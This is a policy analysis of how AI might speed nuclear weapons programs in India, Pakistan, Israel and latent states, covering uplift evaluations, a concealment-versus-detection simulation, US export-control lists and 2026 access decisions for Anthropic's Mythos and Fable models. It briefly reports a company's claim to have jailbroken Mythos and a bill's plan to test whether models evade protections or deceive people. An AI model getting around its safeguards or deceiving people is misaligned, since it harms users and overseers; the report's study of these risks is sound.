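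Anthropic left nuclear weapons out of its thresholds, arguing that materials are the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, supports that argument in its *Research Update* (2026). It held workshops with nuclear security experts and concluded that the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge.

Those workshops were about people who might sabotage civilian sites or steal material from them. The organizers left out weapons development because assessing it requires classified information. The workshops' conclusion therefore does not apply to states that already have their own material. In the table above, materials are the bottleneck only for the third program.

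Even for a program without material, the argument holds only if AI does not change M. If AI cut the third program's M by 10%, from 60 months to 54, the weapon would be ready six months sooner, which is more time than the first program saves by using AI in all of its weapons work.

Experts disagree somewhat about how likely this is. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI could help optimize and troubleshoot enrichment, but that the complexity of the process and the shortage of data would limit its help. They expected 3D printing and robotics to bring incremental gains for non-nuclear parts and were skeptical about the most sensitive components. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are more worried, arguing that language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and that a state could combine this advice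 with 3D printing to make parts that export controls are meant to deny it.

Neither work cites a case in which AI shortened a country's production of fissile material. A state still has to build, supply and run a plant, and good advice can speed up those steps only so far. The materials argument therefore seems mostly right for states that start from nothing. It would need revisiting if AI began to speed up heavy engineering in general.

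AI could affect how easily a program is hidden as well as how fast it advances. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have long concentrated on material production because it needs large buildings or gives off detectable traces. Weapons work can take place in small laboratories and is much harder to see. If AI and better machine tools shrank the plants that make the material, other countries would lose some of their best warning. But AI also helps analysts, who already use it to examine satellite images and to search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases.

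### A simulation of hiding against finding

Allison and Herzog built a simulation of this contest. They gave one score to technologies that help a state conceal a weapons program and another to technologies that help others detect it. The difference between the two scores is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the concealment score and D the detection score in year t. In 2025, P is 20 and D is 50. Concealment then grows along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps, as it has tended to do after crises. States start an average of 0.05 secret programs a year, or one every 20 years. As concealment gains on detection, each program's chance of discovery falls, but never below 10%.

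The six main scenarios combine three speeds of AI progress with two paths for detection. On the ordinary path, detection gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7. On the path Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and detectors also become more precise. A second run of the scenarios adds opportunism, meaning that states start up to four times as many secret programs once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected programs over ten years.

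| AI progress (doubling time of concealment technology) | Ordinary detection | Moonshot detection | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 undetected programs in the decade corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one. With the moonshot, the chance is still 59%. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if concealment improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they expect that controls on AI and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons will matter more.

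Without opportunism, the results depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. At that point, a program abruptly goes from almost certain discovery to a 90% chance of escaping notice. With 0.05 programs a year, that gives 0.045 undetected programs for each remaining year of the decade. Concealment overtakes ordinary detection after about 6.3 years in the limited case, 4.4 in the disruptive case and 1.1 in the transformative case. Multiplying the years left by 0.045 gives nearly the same figures as the first column of the table. The moonshot fails in the transformative case because concealment overtakes detection before most of the upgrades arrive.

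That date depends on inputs that are mostly assumptions. The scores do not measure anything directly. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values, the ceiling, the size of the jumps, the gap at which opportunism begins and the strength of that opportunism because they seemed plausible. They describe the index as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast.

Somewhat more evidence supports the attempt rate. Allison and Herzog assumed that about ten technically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret program, for a combined rate of 0.05 a year. As a check, they counted four secret efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding the two that began before 1991 gives a rate of 0.06 a year, close to their assumption. The count cannot include undiscovered programs.

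The growth rates are the most doubtful input. The seven-month doubling time comes from a trend in what AI models can do, but the simulation applies it to a state's whole ability to hide a weapons program. That ability includes making fissile material secretly, which depends on buildings, equipment and power supplies that improve more slowly than software. The ceiling of 120 is supposed to represent these physical limits, but it is more than twice the starting score for detection. If physical limits constrain concealment more than the ceiling does, the transformative case exaggerates the danger.

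The simulation also gives each of the roughly ten capable states the same chance of starting a program, whatever its politics or alliances. It does not cover further work on existing arsenals, so it has little bearing on India, Pakistan or Israel.

### Skills that are hard to write down

A different objection concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and cannot fully put into words. Bajema and Zarka describe it as the judgment and improvisation of experienced technicians and the dexterity that delicate work requires. A model can list the steps of a procedure and suggest what went wrong, but someone still has to carry out the steps. Several experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed doubted that anyone who needed AI for basic technical questions could put the answers into practice.

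The objection has some historical support. Allison and Herzog discuss the political scientist Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programs. Complicated equipment, a lack of tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier efforts, even when a government had the hardware.

In their reply, Allison and Herzog point out that, unlike specialized machinery, general-purpose AI is already in use at businesses and universities, so a government can recruit people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations. They also expect language models to guide less experienced staff through unfamiliar work, passing on some of the know-how that used to require a mentor.

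Ukraine's example shows that a state can quickly find people who are good with a new tool, but not that the tool can replace experience in handling nuclear materials, which few civilians acquire. Bajema and Zarka name developments that could weaken the barrier further, such as AI combined with capable robots, or models that match human knowledge in every field and advance science on their own. Models have improved a great deal since their 2025 survey, so its respondents probably underestimated what today's models can do on a computer, but the point about manual skill is less outdated.

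This is mostly a dispute about k, the share of weapons work that AI can speed up. If tacit knowledge limits k to 0.2, the second program in the table saves 3.6 months instead of nine. If robots and better guidance raise k to 0.8, it saves 14.4 months. Nobody has published a measured value for k.

The objection is also weaker for latent states than for beginners. A country with a large nuclear industry already employs people who handle radioactive material, machine precise parts and run complicated plants, though they would still have to learn the skills specific to weapons. A country without such an industry would need to train or hire people for nearly everything, and it would probably also lack fissile material.

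### What tests of nuclear uplift have measured

No public study or government test from 2026 appears to measure how much a model would help a state build or improve nuclear weapons. Existing tests cover amateurs, filters or the choices models make.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment, run by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked with the internet alone, another worked with an unreleased model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. An improvement counted as "material" uplift only if it was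 statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. After Amazon added protections, they no longer met it in a second round of tests. The model gave these amateurs no material uplift on the nuclear plans, although experts rated 26% of the assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction or better.

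The nuclear participants had taken no more than two courses in nuclear science. They played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and take it across a border. They did not have to design or build a weapon. The result therefore fits the view that materials are a serious obstacle for criminals, but it has almost no bearing on a government that already has the material and employs nuclear engineers.

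Government specialists have tested models more directly but have published little about the results. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA had been probing Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. After a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons, which the company turned into an automatic filter. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons-related queries in a preliminary test on artificial examples and raised no false alarms. That test measured how well the filter recognizes the subject, not how much the model would help a weapons scientist if the filter were off.

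Another government effort seems to leave out nuclear weapons. In 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced that a task force would assess leading companies' models before release. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the subjects of these assessments as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) compares countries, including India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Japan, by measuring what models tend to choose in invented scenarios. In the proliferation scenarios, Israel's overall rate was more than twice that of any other country. This may matter to a government that asks a model for strategic advice, but it does not indicate whether the model could help that government's engineers.

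A proper test of uplift to a state would compare weapons specialists working with and without a model. A company could hardly run this test alone because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers lack the sensitive information needed to identify realistic dangers, design good tests and set thresholds. NNSA has both the information and the specialists, but its staff might find a model less useful than a new program's scientists would, because they already know far more.

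Two members of Congress want the Energy Department to do more of this work. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in July, that would require developers to give the department access to their most advanced systems so that it can test them for nuclear risks. It would apply to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, and Congress would receive a first report within a year. The tests would check whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their protections, deceive people or behave unpredictably. The department could also compare expert teams with and without a model, but the announcement does not mention such a comparison. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

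## How export rules and company country lists place these states

American officials were sorting countries by nuclear risk long before AI became a concern. The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, and the Energy Department controls American help to foreign civilian nuclear projects. Both departments keep lists of countries, which are the closest thing to an official classification of India, Pakistan and Israel. The lists are inconsistent because officials wrote them at different times and for different purposes.

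### How an export rule reaches a decision

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, cover nearly everything that leaves the United States and some goods made abroad with American technology. The bureau's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* sets out two steps for exporters. The exporter first classifies the item. Sensitive items have entries on the Commerce Control List, and the rest are classified as EAR99. The exporter then looks up the destination on the Country Chart. If the chart shows that the item needs a license for that country, an exception may still let the exporter ship without applying for one.

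Two further checks, on end use and end user, can require a license even for harmless items. Section 744.2 of the regulations (*Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* in the eCFR) requires a license for any item if the exporter knows it will be used "directly or indirectly" in nuclear explosive work or in certain other nuclear activities. The Entity List names organizations to which exports of some or all items require a license, and usually indicates whether officials will lean toward approval or denial.

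An American company can normally ship an EAR99 laboratory instrument to a university in Tokyo or Delhi without a license. It needs a license if the buyer is an Indian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, and officials start from a presumption of approval. It also needs one if the buyer is a Pakistani firm that the Commerce Department has listed as a supplier to Pakistan's missile program, but officials then start from a presumption of denial. If the company knows that the Delhi university wants the instrument for weapons research, it needs a license for that sale too.

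Officials reviewing an application under the nuclear end-use rule also consider the importing country's "nonproliferation credentials". They ask whether it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar agreement, has all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, and has a civil nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Japan and South Korea meet all three conditions. India meets only the third, and Pakistan and Israel meet none. Iran has joined the treaty but is in breach of its safeguards agreement.

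The regulation assigns no weights to these factors, and it adds others, such as the government's conduct and intelligence about its nuclear intentions. Officials can therefore approve an export to India even though India fails the treaty test, or refuse one to a treaty member whose plans they distrust.

### Where the nuclear lists put the six states

The table shows the six states' positions on the lists that deal with nuclear exports.

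| State | In the nuclear-concern country group (D:2) | Exempt from the nuclear end-use rule | Generally authorized for nuclear assistance | Nuclear bodies or suppliers on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | No | Yes: reactors outside IAEA safeguards, enrichment and reprocessing facilities, heavy-water plants |
| Pakistan | Yes | No | No | Yes: state laboratories and many private suppliers |
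| Israel | Yes | No | No | Yes: the nuclear research center at Dimona, added in 1997 |
| Iran | Yes | No | No | Yes, on top of a near-total embargo |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes | No |

The first column comes from the country groups in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D lists countries of concern, and its D:2 column covers nuclear concerns. Some less sensitive nuclear-related items need a license only for China, Macau and D:2 countries, which include Israel but not India. The Bureau explains that the most sensitive items in this category need a license everywhere except in certain member countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate rules for nuclear exports. Japan and South Korea are members but India is not, so exporters need a license to send those items to India, as they do for Israel.

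The exemptions in the second column are older, and some of the omissions are odd. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 744* of the Code of Federal Regulations exempts 22 countries from the nuclear end-use rule. The list includes Japan but not South Korea, although both are treaty allies without nuclear weapons, and it was last amended in April 2001. Poland and the Czech Republic, which had joined NATO by that date, are also missing, so South Korea's absence probably does not reflect any particular distrust.

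Read literally, the exemption means this rule would require no license even if an exporter knew an item was for a Japanese bomb. Other laws and America's treaty obligations would still apply. The drafters presumably thought the case too unlikely to need a rule. They were judging Japan by its intentions, since its abilities alone would suggest a rule was needed.

The third column concerns Part 810, the Energy Department's rule on nuclear technology and assistance. It matters for AI because it covers knowledge and advice, though it exempts public information. American companies must report exports to destinations on the rule's approved list but do not need advance approval. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) counted 51 such destinations after adding Thailand in April. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810* lists Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam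 among them. Enrichment and reprocessing technology needs specific approval for every destination, including Japan.

India has a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington but, like China, is not on the Part 810 list, so American companies can work there only with individual permission. In March 2025 the reactor company Holtec received approval to share small-reactor technology with three named Indian companies, on condition that they use it only for peaceful work under IAEA safeguards. This approval is narrower than a place on the list, and its conditions apply to particular companies.

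### India's path from sanctions to partnership

American export policy treated India and Pakistan much alike in 1998. US law required sanctions on both after their nuclear tests that May. In November, the Commerce Department adopted a policy of denying licenses to export nuclear and missile items to either country and put many of their government bodies and companies on the Entity List. President George W. Bush waived the test-related sanctions on both in September 2001, when his administration wanted their help after the 9/11 attacks.

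After that, India's treatment improved much faster. In July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open civilian nuclear trade. The main international obstacle was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had created in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Its guidelines bar most nuclear sales to a state outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India could not accept those safeguards and keep its arsenal.

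In September 2008 the group's members agreed by consensus to exempt India from the condition, which allowed them to sell to Indian civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. India had promised to separate its civilian and military plants, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology, and align its export controls with the group's.

Supporters argued that the exception would bring more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. India had agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, to inspectors. Critics pointed out that the other eight could still serve the military, and that imported uranium for civilian reactors would free India's own limited supply for weapons. They also worried about the message the exception would send to countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get the same trade. Pakistan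 sought a similar exception without success, though China has continued to build reactors there. Beijing argues that a deal it made before joining the group in 2004 covers them.

After a joint statement by President Barack Obama and Singh in November 2010, Commerce issued a rule, *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls*, that removed Indian defense and space organizations from the Entity List. The rule also took India out of three country groups, including the nuclear-concern group, and added it to the group for members of a missile-control arrangement. In 2018 Commerce moved India into a group of close partners eligible for a broad license exception, although India had not joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

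The United States lifted restrictions on the nuclear bodies last. The Wire's *US Removes Three Indian Entities* reports that Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, announced in New Delhi on 6 January 2025 that the United States would lift restrictions on Indian nuclear organizations. Ten days later, the Commerce Department removed Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center (BARC) from its Entity List. BARC conducts civilian research, but its scientists also designed India's nuclear weapons.

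The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) cites energy cooperation and supplies of critical minerals as reasons for removing BARC from the list. Alan Estevez, then the official in charge of export controls, calls the Entity List "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior" and describes additions as consequences and removals as incentives. BARC's removal was therefore partly a reward for partnership, and is weak evidence that it had stopped weapons work.

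According to the Federal Register notice (2025), India has openly tested nuclear weapons and is not among the countries exempt from the nuclear end-use rule. An exporter who knows or has reason to know that an item will be used in nuclear explosive work still needs a license, whoever the Indian buyer is. Before the change, exporters needed a license to send BARC any item covered by the regulations. Now they have to find out what BARC wants the item for, which is hard at a laboratory that does both civilian and weapons work. An AI company with a customer there would face the same difficulty.

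### Pakistani suppliers and the Israeli exception that never came

Ten weeks after the Indian removals, Commerce added 19 Pakistani firms to the Entity List. According to the Federal Register's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), 12 had contributed to Pakistan's "unsafeguarded nuclear activities" and seven to its ballistic missile program. Commerce also listed a Chinese trading company for helping the nuclear work. It had added 16 entities under Pakistan the previous October, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 26 Entities to the Entity List* (2024) shows. Pakistan called the March listings biased and harmful to the aims of export control, according to Arab News' *US sanctions 19 Pakistani firms over ‘unsafeguarded’ nuclear, ballistic missile program activities*.

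India has nuclear activities outside IAEA safeguards, and the facilities involved remain on the Entity List. But the US Commerce Department reviews applications to supply them case by case, with a presumption of approval for items that are not on the Commerce Control List. For Pakistan, the department looks for the private firms that buy on behalf of the nuclear program.

Pakistan's complaint therefore has some basis, but favoritism does not explain the whole difference. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In December 2024, a senior White House official warned that Pakistan was developing missiles that could eventually reach the United States. The nuclear end-use rule lists secret or illegal procurement and the risk that goods will be passed on among its license factors.

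Israel has had neither India's formal exception nor Pakistan's run of new nuclear listings. It was the first country on the Entity List. The Federal Register's *Entity List* (1997) has a single entry, Ben Gurion University, and required a license to send it computers within a certain range of processing power. A cheap phone now far exceeds that range. A few months later, Commerce added Israel's nuclear research center at Dimona, along with nuclear bodies in India and Pakistan, and it appears never to have removed the Dimona center.

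More recent Israeli additions to the Entity List have been unrelated to nuclear weapons. In 2021 Commerce added NSO Group and Candiru for supplying spyware to foreign governments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). Israel remains in the nuclear-concern group. India's rehabilitation required a public agreement on which of its nuclear plants were military, and Israel could hardly make one while refusing to confirm that it has any military plants.

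### The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed it

In January 2025, the same week BARC came off the Entity List, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the first American rule to sort every country by how much advanced AI computing it could have, using three groups that commentators called tiers.

The United States and 18 partners, including Japan and South Korea, formed the top tier and could receive advanced chips with few limits. Macau and countries under American arms embargoes, including Iran, formed the bottom tier and were largely barred from receiving them. India, Pakistan and Israel were in the middle tier with all the remaining countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Singapore. Buyers without special approval in a middle-tier country could together obtain about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Trusted data-center companies could apply for more, and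 small orders did not count toward the limit.

The rule also introduced Commerce's first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. It restricted exports of unpublished weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The drafters mainly wanted to keep the largest AI data centers in trusted countries and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Having nuclear weapons did not affect a country's placement. Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons program, faced the same basic limit as Pakistan.

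In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce objected that the rule insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the administration's position as non-enforcement.

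By July 2026 no new set of tiers had replaced it, and Commerce was using the older country groups for chips, along with agreements with individual governments. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that most destinations outside the Group D columns for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes can generally receive advanced chips without a license. India, Japan and South Korea are in none of these columns. Pakistan is in the missile technology column, so chip exports there need a license. Israel is in that column too, but it is exempt because it also belongs to a group of partner countries that the chip rule leaves out of the license requirement.

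Countries can change groups as part of a deal. In July 2026 Commerce removed the UAE from the missile column and the chemical and biological column. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) links the upgrade to a 1-gigawatt AI data center, the first part of a much larger complex planned in Abu Dhabi. The UAE had been a "Major Defense Partner" since 2024, when India was the only other country with that title. The upgrade reflects investment and diplomacy at least as much as any new finding about missiles.

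Case-by-case treatment has drawbacks even for countries it favors. Cromer (2026), in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation*, argues that Washington's move away from a rules-based system is leading India to avoid relying too heavily on American technology. A favorable place in today's groups is less useful to India if another administration can change it in a week.

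### Training models for weapons programs

On the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, Commerce warned in new guidance that supplying advanced chips could require a license if the supplier knows that someone will use them to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning applies when the training is for an organization headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

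The guidance describes three situations. In the first, an exporter sells chips to a foreign data center, knowing that it will do such training for an embargoed customer. In the second, a data center that already has the chips starts using them for that purpose. In the third, an American provides services or other support for the training. A Chinese or Iranian weapons institute therefore cannot avoid the rules by renting computers in Malaysia.

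Of the six states, the guidance covers only Iran. It would not apply to a Pakistani, Indian or Israeli missile laboratory that rented the same computers. Commerce chose the countries based on arms embargoes and mainly had China in mind, so the guidance omits three states that are known or believed to be improving their nuclear arsenals.

The older nuclear end-use rule partly fills this gap. It covers any item used directly or indirectly in nuclear explosive work, including research and design, outside the 22 exempt countries. A company that knew its chips would train a model for Pakistani or Indian warhead designers would seem to need a license, regardless of what the 2025 guidance covers. Officials have not publicly explained how indirect a use can be and still fall under the rule. Training a model on weapons data is a fairly clear case, but training a general model that weapons scientists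 later use along with everyone else is not.

Until recently, the country groups had little direct effect on who could use an American chatbot. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A directive in June 2026 departed from that position for two Anthropic models.

The regulations restrict people as well as goods, so an American needs a license to knowingly support the development of nuclear explosives in a country outside the exempt list. That could apply to an AI company's staff if they helped an Indian or Israeli weapons team adapt a model. It would seldom apply to ordinary online accounts, because the company rarely knows what a user is working on.

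### Which countries the companies serve

Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. Both lists have included India, Pakistan, Israel, Japan and South Korea and left out Iran, China, Russia and North Korea. The table compares these lists with the government rules on AI.

| State | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips, July 2026 | Covered by the May 2025 guidance | Served by Anthropic and OpenAI |
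|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Middle tier | Generally no license | No | Yes |
| Pakistan | Middle tier | License required | No | Yes |
| Israel | Middle tier | Generally no license | No | Yes |
| Iran | Bottom tier | Embargoed | Yes | No |
| Japan | Top tier | Generally no license | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Top tier | Generally no license | No | Yes |

The companies have not published a country-by-country explanation of these choices. Sanctions law accounts for Iran's absence, while China's also reflects the companies' own security concerns. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by organizations from unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate. It worried that such owners could be forced to share data or help their governments' military and intelligence services. It did not apply the ownership rule to Pakistani or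 Indian companies, whose home countries are on its supported list.

A country list of this kind mostly determines who can open an ordinary account. It does not distinguish a student in Lahore from an engineer at Khan Research Laboratories, the enrichment complex near Islamabad that the US Commerce Department has listed since the 1990s. The companies also forbid weapons work and require customers to obey American export and sanctions law. But if the engineer signs up privately and doesn't mention their employer, the company has to rely on its model protections.

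### Why the lists disagree

One table puts Israel in the nuclear-concern group with Iran, but under the other it can buy advanced chips on much the same terms as Japan. Officials use the nuclear-concern group to help examine items that could end up in an unsafeguarded reactor or a warhead, so Israel's uninspected site at Dimona matters more there than its friendly ties with Washington. Those ties count for more under the chip rules, which are directed at China and its suppliers.

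Pakistan's position depends on whether a list covers the whole country or specific organizations within it. The Entity List can restrict a supplier in Rawalpindi without restricting the textile mill next door, while the Diffusion Rule and the companies' lists treat the country as a unit. Extending the Entity List's restrictions to Pakistan's whole population of about 250 million would cut off millions of people who have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. But it would be hard to defend giving the country's weapons laboratories the access that the companies allow Pakistan as a whole.

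India shows that a country's label can change long before or after the underlying facts do. Its arsenal grew throughout the years when Commerce relaxed the rules, and officials never claimed otherwise. They decided that a partnership with India was worth more than continued pressure over weapons it was not going to give up. But they kept the controls on its unsafeguarded plants and on nuclear explosive work, which would add most directly to the arsenal.

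None of these lists measures uplift. The Part 810 list comes closest because it covers technical advice, but it was designed for reactor companies. A 2015 rewrite aimed to keep the rule effective and efficient as the civilian market grew (Federal Register, 2015). A developer that used any of these lists to decide who may use a strong model would also be adopting the purpose the list was written for. Under the Diffusion Rule's tiers, for example, Japan would receive the most generous access, although latent states like Japan may have the most to gain from AI. That may still be the right decision, but it would rest on trust in the Japanese government, and the developer would need a way to notice if that trust stopped being justified.

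## Who got access to the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, too risky for general sale, so the company and the US government had to choose its users and could not rely on a list of supported countries alone. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave it to about 50 organizations, mostly in the United States and Britain, so that they could fix their own systems before others had similar tools. Later decisions about this model and its successors showed how gray-zone states fare when access is scarce.

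### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as operators of services such as power, water and communications, and suppliers of software that many others rely on. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic did not name the organizations or the countries.

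The Financial Times named 14 countries, according to Business Today: India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. India was the only one with nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* (2026) calls India's inclusion notable because the country belongs neither to NATO nor to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and Switzerland are also outside both groups, but Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States, and Switzerland has no nuclear weapons.

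Israel and Pakistan are not on the list, but that does not prove that Anthropic excluded them. The new partners also included the American company Okta, and adding the United States brings the count to 15 countries. Anthropic said there were more than 15, so at least one is unaccounted for. It could be Britain, which already had partners in the program, or Israel, or another country.

Neither Business Today nor Outlook Business identifies an Israeli or Pakistani partner, but some Israelis may have had access through their employers. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks among the program's founding members. All three employ many engineers in Israel and India, and far fewer in Pakistan. Each company's internal rules would determine whether those engineers could use Mythos.

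### An order that covered every foreigner

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released two stronger models. It put Fable 5 on general sale with most cybersecurity and biology questions blocked. It reserved Mythos 5, the same model with some of those protections removed, for a smaller group that included Glasswing partners.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving foreign nationals either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any "foreign person", wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, the company could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

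The order applied equally to a Japanese bank, an Indian ministry, a Pakistani student and an Iranian intelligence officer. In practice it hurt America's friends the most, because Anthropic already did not serve Iran, China, Russia or North Korea. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it days later.

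An administration official gave the reasons in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Another company had claimed that it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning get around its protections, and the official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems against attack. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The dispute was about hacking, and neither side mentioned nuclear weapons.

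### Two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This power is not limited to particular countries.

The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company that it needs a license because its product might reach certain foreign military-intelligence services. The February 2025 version of BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and to two country groups that contain Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria. It names two Iranian services, one in the Revolutionary Guards and one in the regular armed forces, but none from India, Pakistan, Israel, Japan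 or South Korea.

Commerce therefore used a rule about the military intelligence services of about ten countries to support a worldwide order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

The choice may be defensible because the rule covers the listed services wherever they operate, and a Russian officer could pose as a customer in Delhi or London. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Commerce was worried about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. If Anthropic could not tell who was behind an account, some of these officials would have evaded a ban on ten countries. But the same officer could also borrow an American's account, which the order did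 not prevent. Mayer Brown describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or use, as unprecedented.

Officials must also review applications under Section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Taken literally, this would have put a Japanese or British request for Mythos 5 at the same initial disadvantage as a Chinese one. Commerce might have been more generous to allies in practice, but this was never tested because it granted exceptions by letter instead.

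It is also legally doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since Commerce had previously said that using remote software does not. A Harvard Law Review article notes that users never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The article finds this reply weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States do not cover finished software, even though people can reverse-engineer it.

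Those rules on releases inside the country would matter for gray-zone states if Commerce used them more selectively. They treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residence. If the June order varied by country, a release to an Indian engineer in Seattle would count as an export to India, and a release to a Pakistani colleague would count as an export to Pakistan. Permanent residents of the United States would be exempt.

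On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce to confirm its legal authority for the order, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global. The Energy Department normally helps review sensitive exports and knows more than Commerce about foreign nuclear programs. Its absence is another sign that officials were not thinking about those programs.

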